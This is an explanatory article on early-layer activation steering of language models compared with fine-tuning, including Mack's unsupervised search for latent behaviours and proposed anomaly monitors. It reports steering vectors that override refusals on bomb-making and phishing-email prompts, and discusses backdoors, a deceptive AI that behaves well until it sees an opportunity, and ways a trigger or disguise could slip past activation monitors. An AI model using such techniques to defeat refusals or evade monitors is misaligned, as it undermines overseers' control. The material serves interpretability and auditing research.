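# Changing a language model's behaviour through its early layers instead of fine-tuning it

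## What is an early-layer intervention, and how does it differ from fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and question. Developers usually change a finished model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further so that its weights change.

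An early-layer intervention makes a small change to the values a language model computes in its early layers as it processes a text. The later layers then continue from the altered values. Unlike fine-tuning, this leaves the trained weights unchanged, but it can still have a large effect on the final answer. In Andrew Mack's *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), one such change made a model comply with a request it had refused, and another made a small model work through sums it had been guessing at.

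### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One such model is Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion weights that anyone can download and inspect. It has 40 layers and a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The model looks up a list of 5,120 numbers for each input token, called the token's embedding, and the 40 layers then process these lists in sequence.

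Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each token position separately. The numbers the model computes at a given layer and position are called activations. In a model with 5,120 activations per position, a 20-token prompt results in 102,400 activations passing from each layer to the next.

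Each of a layer's two parts computes an output and adds it to the list it receives, rather than overwriting the list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. They point out that whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of anything a researcher adds, so a list of numbers added after layer 7 of Qwen3-14B becomes part of the input to more than thirty later layers.

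After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for each of the 151,669 tokens, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Adding a vector

The simplest intervention is one addition:

h → h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers with as many entries as h, and the number a sets its strength. You can also picture v as an arrow with a direction and a length. A negative a pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The model uses the altered h to compute the later layers and the tokens it has yet to generate. Im and Li (2025) write the operation the same way in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, but fold the strength into v.

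Papers call a, the strength of the added vector, the coefficient, the multiplier or the scale. Its value is hard to interpret without knowing the layer. In Omar Ayyub's 2026 post *Power Steering: Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian*, the typical size of MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B was 5–15 in the early layers and 100–700 in the late ones. A fixed strength of 10 therefore made the text incoherent when applied at early layers and had hardly any effect at late ones. Ayyub fixed both problems by scaling the added vector to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream at each layer.

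The source layer is the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Some methods also need a later target layer, where they measure how the vector has changed the activations. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand derive their vectors entirely from the relation between these two layers. Ayyub's experiments on Qwen3-14B used layer 7 as the source and layer 32 as the target.

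### Changing the weights, and the other places to intervene

In fine-tuning, a developer collects examples of the wanted behaviour and runs them through the model. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to make the wanted output more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a variant of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 5,120-by-5,120 weight matrix holds about 26 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction to it is the product of a 5,120-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-5,120 matrix, so training sets only 81,920 numbers.

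Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from human judgements. People say which of several answers they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers get a higher predicted score. Researchers very often apply steering to models that have already been through RLHF, such as Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which a good part of the steering literature uses.

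Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort all these techniques by where they act: on the input, the weights or the activations. They compare the weights to a landscape and the model's computation to a path across it. Prompting changes where the path starts, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, and steering deflects the path partway along. To stop a chat model from agreeing with silly ideas, for example, someone can write an instruction at the top of the conversation, train the model on examples of polite disagreement, or subtract a "sycophancy" vector from its activations while it answers. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested such a vector on the smallest Llama 2 model by asking it about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the vector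 and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted it.

The division into three is for convenience, and some techniques fit more than one category. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) list two more places to intervene: the step where the model picks a token from its scores, and the token embeddings. To intervene on the embeddings, a technique called soft prompting, a developer trains lists of numbers that go into the model as if they were words. This changes both the input and the first activations.

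### Making a vector for a known behaviour

The standard recipe for a steering vector is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. It needs a behaviour that somebody has already named and a set of two-option questions about it. Each question becomes a pair of texts, identical except for the last letter: one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the answer that shows its opposite. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer at the position of that letter, and subtracts. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all N pairs:

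v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ comes from the text with the behaviour and hᵢ⁻ from the text without it.

In a toy example, a model's activations are lists of two numbers. In the first pair of texts, the one with the behaviour ends in "A" and gives (3, 1), and the one without it ends in "B" and gives (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). The second pair swaps the letters. The text with the behaviour ends in "B" and gives (4, 5), and the one without it ends in "A" and gives (2, 4), so the difference is (2, 1). The average difference is v = (2, 0). The second number is one higher for "B" than for "A" in both pairs, so its differences cancel in the average. The first number is two higher with the behaviour in both pairs, so its difference remains. If a new prompt produces h = (0.5, 3), steering with strength 1.5 adds 1.5v and gives (3.5, 3).

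Im and Li prove that, of all fixed vectors, the average difference brings the "without" activations closest to their "with" partners, as measured by mean squared error. Because the proof doesn't cover what later layers do with the shifted activations, it can't by itself show that the average is the best vector for changing behaviour. Their experiments give some evidence that it is. On a 7-billion-weight Llama chat model and seven behaviours, they compared CAA with two methods that use the direction of greatest variation in the activations and with one that uses a trained classifier. CAA had the highest multiple-choice accuracy on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, it reached 90%, against 62% to 82% for the others.

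CAA also takes little compute, because it only runs the model forwards, without the backward passes that training needs. Panickssery and colleagues say one vector takes under five minutes to generate on a single graphics processor.

The idea goes back to activation addition, which Turner and colleagues based on a single pair of prompts. To get a "love" vector, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added this vector near the beginning of the prompt "I hate you because", the model gave an affectionate completion. A vector from one pair is noisy, and Panickssery and colleagues found that the technique did not work consistently across behaviours, so CAA averages over hundreds of pairs. Subramani and colleagues had already searched for steering vectors by gradient descent in 2022, and the technique of adding "smile" directions to generated faces is several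 years older still. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists CAA among the methods that need no optimisation, alongside methods that optimise their interventions directly and methods that use another network to generate them.

### How early is "early"?

The source layer is commonly layer 7 or 8, though nobody has defined where "early" ends. Mack writes of an "early-ish" layer and illustrates his method with layer 6 as the source and layer 10 as the target. Ayyub uses layer 7 in Qwen3-14B, which is less than a fifth of the way through its 40 layers. His best vector for arithmetic in Qwen3-1.7B also came from layer 7, a quarter of the way through that model's 28 layers. Choosing an early layer leaves most of the network to turn the change into coherent behaviour. Intervening at the very first layers tends to backfire, though. In Ayyub's map of Qwen3-8B, some vectors at those layers changed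 the output a great deal by making it incoherent.

Researchers usually add CAA vectors at later layers. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and got the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and Ayyub applied his own CAA vector at layer 22 of 40. Most people would call these middle layers. Activation addition is harder to classify as early or middle, because a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2-XL, an old OpenAI model, but Turner and colleagues also write that the middle layers are the most effective in general.

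Two experiments "at layer 7" may be a layer apart, because some software counts layers from zero and some from one. Papers also differ in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues add it to the input of the layer they name, while Ayyub adds it to the output.

### A fixed vector is also a changed bias

The contrast between changing weights and changing activations is easy to overstate. The last step of an MLP multiplies its internal activations x by a weight matrix W and, in many architectures, adds a fixed list of numbers b, the bias. The result, Wx + b, goes into the residual stream. Now add a steering vector at that point, at every token position:

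(Wx + b) + a·v = Wx + (b + a·v)

The right-hand side is an ordinary, unsteered model whose bias is b + a·v. It gives the same output as the steered model on every prompt. If the architecture has no bias at that point, b is a list of zeros and the argument still holds. Others have made this point in passing. Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms", and Mack describes his as a bias on the MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues add that a bias can always be folded into a weight matrix by giving the network one dimension whose value is always 1.

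Adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias only if the vector is the same at every position. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes this case, with a CAA vector added at every token position just after one layer's MLP. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs only after the end of the user's prompt. A bias acts on all tokens alike, so it can't reproduce their method or the effect of an operator switching a vector on halfway through a conversation.

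A LoRA correction changes a model's weights, but it can have far more in common with a steering vector than with fine-tuning the whole model. Mack trained LoRA corrections to the MLP output weights W of a single early layer, using the same objective as for his steering vectors. In the smallest case, rank 1, the correction to W is the product of a column p and a row q. It adds (q·x)·p to the residual stream, where x is the input to W. This is a steering vector p whose strength, q·x, the model recomputes at every token from its own activations.

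It is more informative to classify methods by how much they change and where than by whether they alter the model's weights. A steering vector for Qwen3-14B consists of 5,120 numbers, fewer than one for every two million weights in the model. Theory and experiment are needed to determine whether so few numbers can have the same effect as fine-tuning. The vector is added at one layer, while full fine-tuning can alter all forty.

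The methods also differ in their objective, and this difference does not follow from the other two. Representation fine-tuning, described by Ostermann and colleagues, acts on activations but trains its intervention on a specific task, much as fine-tuning does. Ordinary fine-tuning, RLHF and CAA also start from a desired behaviour, expressed as examples, preferences or contrasting pairs. Mack's objective is to find a small change at the source layer that alters the activations at the target layer as much as possible, without specifying a behaviour in advance. The researcher finds out what behaviour the change produces by reading the output.

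## What do researchers hope to gain by it?

Researchers perturb a model's activations either to control a known behaviour or to discover new ones. For control, a developer has already chosen a behaviour, such as politeness or refusal, and wants to turn it up or down with little compute. For discovery, an auditor wants to find out what the model can do that nobody has thought to ask for. Both methods add a vector to the residual stream, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different criteria for success. A control vector is good if the model reliably does what the developer chose, while a discovery vector can be good even if the model does something awful, as long as the result is coherent and the auditor didn't already know about it.

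### Control

Steering is supposed to need less data and computation than fine-tuning, be easy to undo, have adjustable strength, and leave the trained weights unchanged. Experiments could refute each of these claims.

One hope is that steering will need less data than fine-tuning. Researchers claim that a vector made from a few hundred examples, or from a single prompt, changes behaviour on prompts that weren't used to make it. But developers can also train a LoRA correction on a small dataset, so steering has an advantage here only if it changes behaviour on new prompts better than fine-tuning on the same few examples does.

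Adding a vector takes little computation when the model runs. In Qwen3-14B, it takes 5,120 additions per token, while the rest of the computation takes roughly 28 billion operations, about two per weight. Most of the work lies in finding the vector and trying out layers and strengths. Ostermann and colleagues rate vectors made from activation differences, such as CAA's, as efficient in both data and computing, but give mixed ratings to vectors found by optimisation. They based these ratings on earlier papers rather than new experiments, and call them "indicative rather than definitive".

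Researchers hardly need an experiment to show that steering is reversible, because removing the vector restores the original model exactly. However, any text the model wrote while steered stays in the conversation and remains part of the model's input. A developer can also store a LoRA correction separately and remove it later, and Ostermann and colleagues rate LoRA as reversible too.

Researchers claim that a larger multiplier produces more of the behaviour over a useful range before the text becomes incoherent.

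Developers hope that a model will keep its other abilities if its weights don't change. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at things its new training examples didn't cover. But leaving the weights unchanged guarantees the old abilities only while the vector is off. While it is on, the vector acts like a changed bias, which can make a model worse at arithmetic just as other weight changes can. Developers can check for this by running unrelated tasks with the vector on. Ostermann and colleagues list such side effects among the open problems, since the direction that represents one concept may also represent part of another.

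### The argument for discovery

According to *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors*, searches for steering vectors are "often confirmatory", in that researchers find an honesty vector because they went looking for honesty. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and his mentor Alex Turner argue for a different kind of search, based on four premises.

*A model holds several modes of behaviour.* Mack calls these latent behaviours, a neutral term, because researchers disagree about what the modes are. His everyday evidence is that a model's performance depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is the standard example of an ability that the right prompt brought out. Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that there are distinct modes, because behaviour that varied smoothly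 with the prompt would look much the same. But the argument relies only on the weaker claim that a model has behaviours which a given set of test prompts fails to bring out.

A prompt shows only one of a model's possible behaviours. If the model fails at a dangerous task, an evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the prompt was wrong. Sampling more answers to the same prompt may not help. If a behaviour begins with five tokens, and the model picks each of them one time in a hundred, the behaviour would turn up about once in ten billion samples.

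Developers normally name a target behaviour before they fine-tune a model, but changing weights doesn't require one. Whether a search needs a named target depends on its objective, and it can do without one whether it changes weights or activations. The *Unsupervised Discovery* experiment trained LoRA corrections at every layer of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and rewarded them for moving the model's output away from the original's. An extra term favoured confident predictions, which kept the text from becoming gibberish. In five of 20 such runs, a steering vector could largely reproduce the resulting behaviour. These vectors included an "empathy" vector and one that made the model ask follow-up questions. The objective specified no behaviour, although the prompts, with settings such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m., were chosen to draw the model out of its usual assistant manner.

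Mack's argument rests mostly on the premise that an auditor may not know what to look for, and Mack supports this premise with the example of backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model behave badly if the prompt contains a certain trigger and normally otherwise. Someone might plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Mack also considers a deceptive AI, which would in effect have a backdoor that nobody planted, because it would behave well until it saw an opportunity to behave badly.

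Mack points out that most defences against backdoors assume the defender knows what the bad behaviour is. Some try to train it away, and others try to find the trigger that produces it. Both approaches are reasonable if the defender knows that the model will, say, print insults, but neither can be applied if the model writes slightly unsafe code for one particular company and nobody has thought of that possibility. A very capable deceptive system could choose a behaviour its overseers hadn't anticipated, and even ordinary data poisoning could produce many rare bad behaviours that safety training doesn't cover.

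If the premises hold, it makes sense to perturb the model's internals without specifying a target behaviour and have people judge the outputs. This still depends on people being able to recognise bad behaviour when they see it. Mack accepts this limit, and thinks the approach is most obviously useful for systems only slightly more intelligent than people, whose unexpected behaviours a human could understand given time to investigate.

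Discovering behaviours can also help developers control a model. Building a good set of contrasting pairs is slow, and developers often can't tell in advance which behaviours a vector can steer. Mack suggests first running an unsupervised search on a few prompts, then building the larger dataset only for the behaviours it finds that seem useful.

### Four criteria for a discovery method

The 2024 post gives three criteria for judging such methods: generalisation, behavioural coverage and usefulness for anomaly detection. It calls them "promises rather than guarantees". The post lists coverage outside the training distribution as an advantage over other tools, and Mack has since made it a separate criterion.

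The main reason to want a vector rather than just a strange answer is generalisation, which means that a perturbation found on one prompt has a consistent effect on others. Suppose an auditor gets a model to write a program with a security hole. Ordinary models write such programs too, so the auditor has learned very little. With a vector, the auditor can give the model 200 different programming tasks and have it do each one both with and without steering. If 120 of the steered programs have holes and only 10 of the unsteered ones do, the vector has a systematic effect. The auditor can then question the steered model and look for what the bad programs have in common. Someone who finds an odd output by trying clever prompts has only that prompt, which may be a freak sequence of tokens. Even with a vector, the auditor needs separate evidence to know whether the model would ever behave this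 way without steering.

Behavioural coverage means that the perturbations together bring out many different behaviours, including unexpected ones. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what a model can do, so researchers plant behaviours and check whether the search finds them. Mack planted backdoors in a small model, and his search found two crude ones but missed a subtler one. Success on planted behaviours is weak evidence about natural ones, which may be easier or harder to reach. Coverage probably also depends on the starting prompt. Ayyub and Strand report that steering is easiest to find on prompts with "decision forks", where the model could plausibly go more than one way. Ideally, researchers would list everything a model might do, which Mack calls enumerative safety. He grants that this may be unachievable and argues for getting as much coverage as possible.

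Coverage outside the training distribution means finding directions in activation space that affect the model's behaviour even if no available text activates them. For example, the trigger for a well-hidden backdoor appears in none of the auditor's data, so a method that learns only from activations on that data may miss the backdoor.

### Perturbations as an alarm

The remaining criterion, anomaly detection, applies to models already in use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic anomaly detection as flagging when a model acts for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can say what those reasons are. The model's answer may still look normal in these cases.

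The usual recipe starts from trusted examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer questions correctly in one context, marked by the name Alice, and to make systematic errors in another, marked by the name Bob. For each trusted Alice example, small classifiers reading the activations at every layer gave a list of numbers x. The detector recorded the average μ of these lists and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers normally vary together. It then scored a new example by its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

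√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single number, this score is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the trusted examples average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new example at 16 scores 3. A high score means only that the new example is unlike the trusted ones.

Mack's proposal would work differently:

1. Before releasing a model, its developers train a large set of perturbations without naming any behaviours, and store them.
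2. While people use the model, a monitor compares its activations with the stored perturbations.
3. If the activations resemble one of them, the monitor raises a flag.
4. Auditors go back to that perturbation, run the model with it on many prompts and decide whether the behaviour is a problem.

The monitor is appealing because an auditor can investigate an alarm by using the matching vector to reproduce the suspected behaviour at will. A high Mahalanobis distance shows only that a case is unusual. However, the monitor can match only what is in the library.

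The post doesn't define "resemble", which could be a serious difficulty because very different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Mack forced the vectors in his bomb-making experiment to be at right angles to one another, and two of them still made the model comply. Auditors could measure resemblance by subtracting the average activations on ordinary prompts and taking the angle between the remainder and each stored vector. But a shift in activations exactly along one of Mack's two vectors would have zero similarity to the other. A real trigger could therefore set off a behaviour in the auditors' library without matching its entry.

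Mack left the proposal for future research, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of it. Results on the general idea are mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors built from many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and they think high-stakes use would need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

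*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports stronger results with a method that estimates how far trusted examples account for the model's response to a new input, instead of comparing activations. On backdoored language models, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across backdoor types, which means that it ranked a random anomalous input above a random normal one at least 98% of the time. It also detected backdoors that an attacker had disguised well enough to defeat detectors that read activations. Mack's monitor would read activations, so the same kind of disguise might defeat it.

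### The contrast with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known existing tool for finding directions in activation space without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training typically minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σᵢ|fᵢ|

where ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ is the reconstruction, dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary and fᵢ is how strongly that direction is active. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. The researcher then studies the directions, called features, one by one.

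Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of text, because it can learn a feature only from examples in which the feature is active. A direction that is never active in the training text doesn't reduce the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder gets no training signal for learning it. Mack therefore expects sparse autoencoders to leave out features that matter only in unusual situations. His own search scores a direction by how much it changes later activations, regardless of how often the direction occurs in ordinary text, and can start from one prompt. He sees the two methods as complementary, with autoencoders cataloguing features broadly and unsupervised steering examining a few high-stakes tasks more closely.

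Mack himself raises a counter-argument. A model may keep track of whether its input is normal or unusual, even when the input is normal. For example, a backdoored model has to check every prompt for the trigger, and that check might leave a trace in its activations even when the trigger is absent. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text could pick up that trace. Mack finds this plausible but not certain, and it would take experiments to find out.

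More generally, sparse autoencoders used with circuit analysis, which traces how a model's parts combine to produce an output, might already find every behaviour that unsupervised steering finds. Mack replies that this too would be worth knowing, since it would give some reassurance about how much the older tools cover. That is a good reason to run the comparison once, but a weaker reason to run an extra search on every new model. The reassurance would also be limited, because two methods can agree and still miss the same backdoor.

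## Why intervene in early layers rather than late ones?

The usual reason for choosing an early layer is a hypothesis about what different layers do. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack suggests that the early layers compute the meanings in a text, the middle layers turn these into a plan for the answer, and the last layers turn the plan into words. If so, a small change at an early layer alters the meanings that go into the plan, and the later layers turn them into a coherent answer.

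Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a mole, and the model would normally interpret this as a mole on the skin. If an intervention in an early layer shifts the interpretation to the animal, the later layers can process the question as they would any other about garden pests. An intervention in the final layer would have to make "trap" and "lawn" more likely and "dermatologist" less likely, each at the right point in the sentence.

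A fixed vector can't do that. After the last layer, the score of a token t is roughly uₜ · h, where uₜ is a fixed list of numbers belonging to that token. Adding a·v to h changes the score by

a·(uₜ · v)

which doesn't depend on the text. (Most models rescale h first, so this is only approximately true.) A steering vector added there gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. This can still matter, since a bonus for "Sure" might get a model to start complying with a request, and it would then continue from its own "Sure". But only a vector added earlier passes through layers that can respond to it differently in different contexts.

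### Do layers really work in stages?

The best-known evidence for stages comes from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, then compared the altered models' predictions with the originals' on a million tokens of text. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of the original accuracy. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined the predictions, spreading probability over a great many tokens. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

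From this and other experiments, Lad and colleagues propose four stages. In the first, detokenization, the model joins up tokens that belong together. For example, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that received "Libertarian" as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian", and had neurons that responded to the whole word. If early layers do this, they should attend mostly to nearby tokens, and Lad and colleagues found that they do attend more to the previous five tokens than later layers do.

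Lad and colleagues call the second stage feature engineering. In this stage, the model builds up more abstract information about the text, such as the places and times it mentions, and small classifiers trained on the activations detect this information much more accurately. But the model makes almost no progress towards choosing the next token. Lad and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer, showing what it would predict if it stopped there. In the third stage, which begins about halfway through the model, it turns this information into predictions, and in the fourth it sharpens those predictions.

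The second stage is the most relevant to steering. Lad and colleagues note that other researchers' steering and patching experiments on sentiment and truth worked best in these layers. (Patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another.) This supports intervening in the first half of the network, but after the first few layers.

However, these experiments don't show the model planning a whole answer at any of the four stages. The features in stage two are used to predict tokens. The closest evidence of planning comes from multiple-choice questions. According to research summarised in *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), models pick an option by its content before they connect it to its letter. The model makes a decision before putting it into words, but a much smaller one than planning a whole answer. Lad and colleagues also describe their evidence for the stages as tentative,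 say that the boundaries are fuzzy, and expect the pattern to vary between tokens.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) supports the last point. It finds that the early layers' top predictions are mostly very common tokens, which are reasonable guesses when the model hasn't yet used much context, and that later layers revise them. The model predicts function words such as "the" correctly in the earliest layers. When the answer to a factual question takes several tokens, the model needs more layers to predict the first token than the rest. A vector added at layer 7 for every token therefore arrives when the model has nearly finished predicting the next word at some positions and has barely started at others.

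Two other results fit poorly with the idea that layers work in sharply separated stages. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measures the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. The first and last layers turn it a lot, while each middle layer turns it only a little, and about half as much in a model with twice as many layers. This looks more like many similar layers making small corrections than a series of specialised stages. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how useful each layer's activations were for tasks that depend on meaning, such as judging whether two sentences are similar. Performance on most of these tasks rose towards the middle layers, dropped, then recovered near the last layers, whereas it should have kept falling if the last layers dealt only with words.

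There is also some evidence that changes to early layers spread further. In *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which studies models trained on protein sequences rather than text, skipping an early layer usually altered later computation more than skipping a late one. The pattern was weaker in one of the models, and several had stretches of early layers that mattered little. Skipping a layer is also different from adding a vector. Overall, there is decent evidence for a rough order from local context to abstract features to predictions, but much less for the plan in the middle of Mack's hypothesis.

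### Moving a vector between layers

Turner and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to test the early layers' contribution directly. They wanted to know whether activation addition was just an indirect way of adding an extra word to the prompt. For example, they made an anger vector for GPT-2-XL from the words "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 of 48. When they added it back at layer 20 with a strength of 10, the model continued the prompt "I think you're" with a stream of abuse.

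If the vector worked only because it contained the word "Anger", the word's embedding should have worked too. To test this, the researchers added the difference between the two embeddings, taken before any layer had processed them, at layer 20 instead. It had at most a very small effect. In the sample they give, the model calls someone "a little bit of a liar" and then complains mildly about payment. They then added, again at layer 20, the difference taken just before layer 2, after two layers of processing. The completions became noticeably angrier, though some were still friendly, and the effect was weaker than that of the normal vector. They concluded that a substantial part of the steering effect depends on processing in the first two layers (numbered 0 and 1).

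That conclusion may be right, but the experiment has a confound. Turner and colleagues point out that residual stream vectors are much shorter in early layers, and they found a large jump in length between layers 0 and 2. The vector from layer 2 may therefore have worked better because the first two layers had turned the word into something closer to the concept of anger, or because the vector was longer. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would separate the two explanations. The comparison also relies on reading sample completions rather than scoring a large number of them.

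Even without the confound, the experiment would show only that an early vector doesn't work well when moved to a later layer, as one would expect if layers represent the same idea differently. An early vector may still work well at its own layer, and another of their experiments suggests that it does. Their wedding vector already worked at the first layer. At layer 6, where it worked best, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering.

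The best layer also seems to depend on the subject. The "love" vector worked best at layer 6, but a vector for conspiracy theories worked best at layer 23, almost halfway through the model. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because conspiracy is the more abstract idea. Two vectors are weak evidence for a rule, but the suggestion fits the idea that models build abstract features gradually.

### Why random pushes fade

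A separate argument for an early source layer, which doesn't depend on stages, is that deep networks are fairly stable against noise. Adding a random vector at an early layer usually changes the model's behaviour little. Turner and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as their anger vector at strength 1 and saw little difference in the text over many runs. At ten times that length, the outputs changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before. Mack likewise found that random vectors of the same length as his learned ones led at most to uninteresting rephrasings, although he calls this a subjective impression.

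A random vector added to the residual stream can have little effect, even though it stays there unless a later layer removes it. One reason is that in a space with 5,120 dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/√5120 of its length, or 1.4%, along any particular direction. If a later layer responds to one direction, a random vector of length 10 moves the activations by only about 0.14 along it. The other reason is that every later layer adds its own output to the stream, so a vector that no layer responds to becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total.

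When later layers do respond to the direction of a push, they write something new into the stream, and the layers after them respond to that in turn. Mack uses this to find useful vectors. If a vector changes later activations by an unusually large amount for its length, the model probably uses that direction in its computation. The test is stricter when the effect has to last through more layers. A push at layer 7 has to last through 25 layers to affect layer 32, whereas even a useless push at layer 30 would have few layers in which to fade.

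However, the effects of random pushes don't disappear completely. Turner and colleagues measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The random vector changed the probabilities more than the anger vector did. The researchers interpret this as the anger vector having a more targeted effect, while the random one presumably made many small changes that hardly affected what the model wrote. A direction can therefore be meaningful without having a large total effect, so a search for large effects could miss it. This doesn't refute Mack's principle, which concerns effects much larger than a random vector's.

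A large effect isn't necessarily useful either. Turner and colleagues also made a vector from the keyboard-mashing text "fdsajl; fs" and scaled it to about the same length as the anger vector. Unlike the random numbers, this vector disrupted the model's writing. It came from real activations, so it probably lay along directions the model uses, in this case to represent gibberish.

### The same length can be a large push or a tiny one

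The length of a push means little without the length of what it is added to. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs grow with depth in all 11 models they measured, and peak in the final layers. At the lengths typical of Qwen3-8B, a steering vector of length 10 is a very different intervention at different depths:

| Typical MLP output | Vector of length 10, as a share of it |
|---|---|
| 5 (early) | 200% |
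| 10 (early) | 100% |
| 100 (late) | 10% |
| 500 (late) | 2% |
| 700 (late) | 1.4% |

Comparing layers using a steering vector of fixed length can be misleading. Early layers can look fragile because the vector overwhelms their activations, while late layers can look unresponsive because the vector is small relative to theirs.

The remedy used on Qwen3-8B, a push 0.35 times as long as the residual stream, corresponds to this formula:

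a = 0.35 · ‖h‖ / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the residual stream and ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector before scaling. The push is 0.35 times as long as the stream, so it has length 14 when the stream has length 40, and length 350 when the stream has length 1,000. The formula uses the residual stream rather than the MLP output because the next layer receives the stream. Layers normally rescale the stream before using it, so the push's effect depends mainly on how far it turns the stream. A push at right angles to the stream turns it by about 19 degrees at any depth.

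The factor of 0.35 has no special justification, though, and the corrected map of Qwen3-8B covers only two prompts. Other experiments have used far stronger pushes. Turner and colleagues estimated that their anger vector at strength 10 was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream they added it to, so it made up about 90% of the result. The model could still write normal sentences, probably because they changed only the first few token positions. So even relative strengths aren't comparable between papers unless the vectors are added at the same token positions.

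### Which layers work best in practice?

The most detailed evidence on which layers to steer is the 2026 layer-pair map of Qwen3-8B. For every pair of source and target layers, it has 12 steering vectors and the KL divergence that each one causes in the model's output. The vectors were found by power iteration, a procedure that takes little compute. When a vector's divergence exceeded 0.5, the model also generated text with that vector applied. For scale, if a model splits its probability evenly between two words and steering raises one of them to 90%, the divergence is about 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which distribution comes first in the formula.

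The most consistently large effects in the map came from layers between "mid-early" and "mid-late", though the details depended on the prompt. In the very earliest layers, some vectors made the text incoherent even after the correction for scale. The final third of the layers had less effect as sources, although they often worked well as targets.

The evidence supports avoiding late layers, but it gives no reason to prefer layer 7 to layer 14. On a prompt asking for a phishing email, the top vector at each of layers 5, 7, 11, 13, 14 and 16 overrode the model's refusal. These vectors pointed in different directions, which is consistent with the idea that a model represents the same choice differently from layer to layer.

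A high divergence on the map sometimes meant only a change of formatting, or one nonsensical token followed by the usual answer. Power iteration also finds a line but doesn't determine which way to push along it. The map covers only one of the two directions, so some layers may look weaker than they are.

Researchers who start from a named behaviour, as in CAA, usually choose middle layers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, illustrate their analysis of steering with layer 16 of a small Llama model. Their paper also argues against relying on a single early layer. Every layer can attend to an instruction in the prompt. A vector added at one layer can fully reproduce the instruction's effect only if later layers take no further information from the instruction, which is less likely the earlier the vector is added. They therefore also test a version that intervenes at every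 layer.

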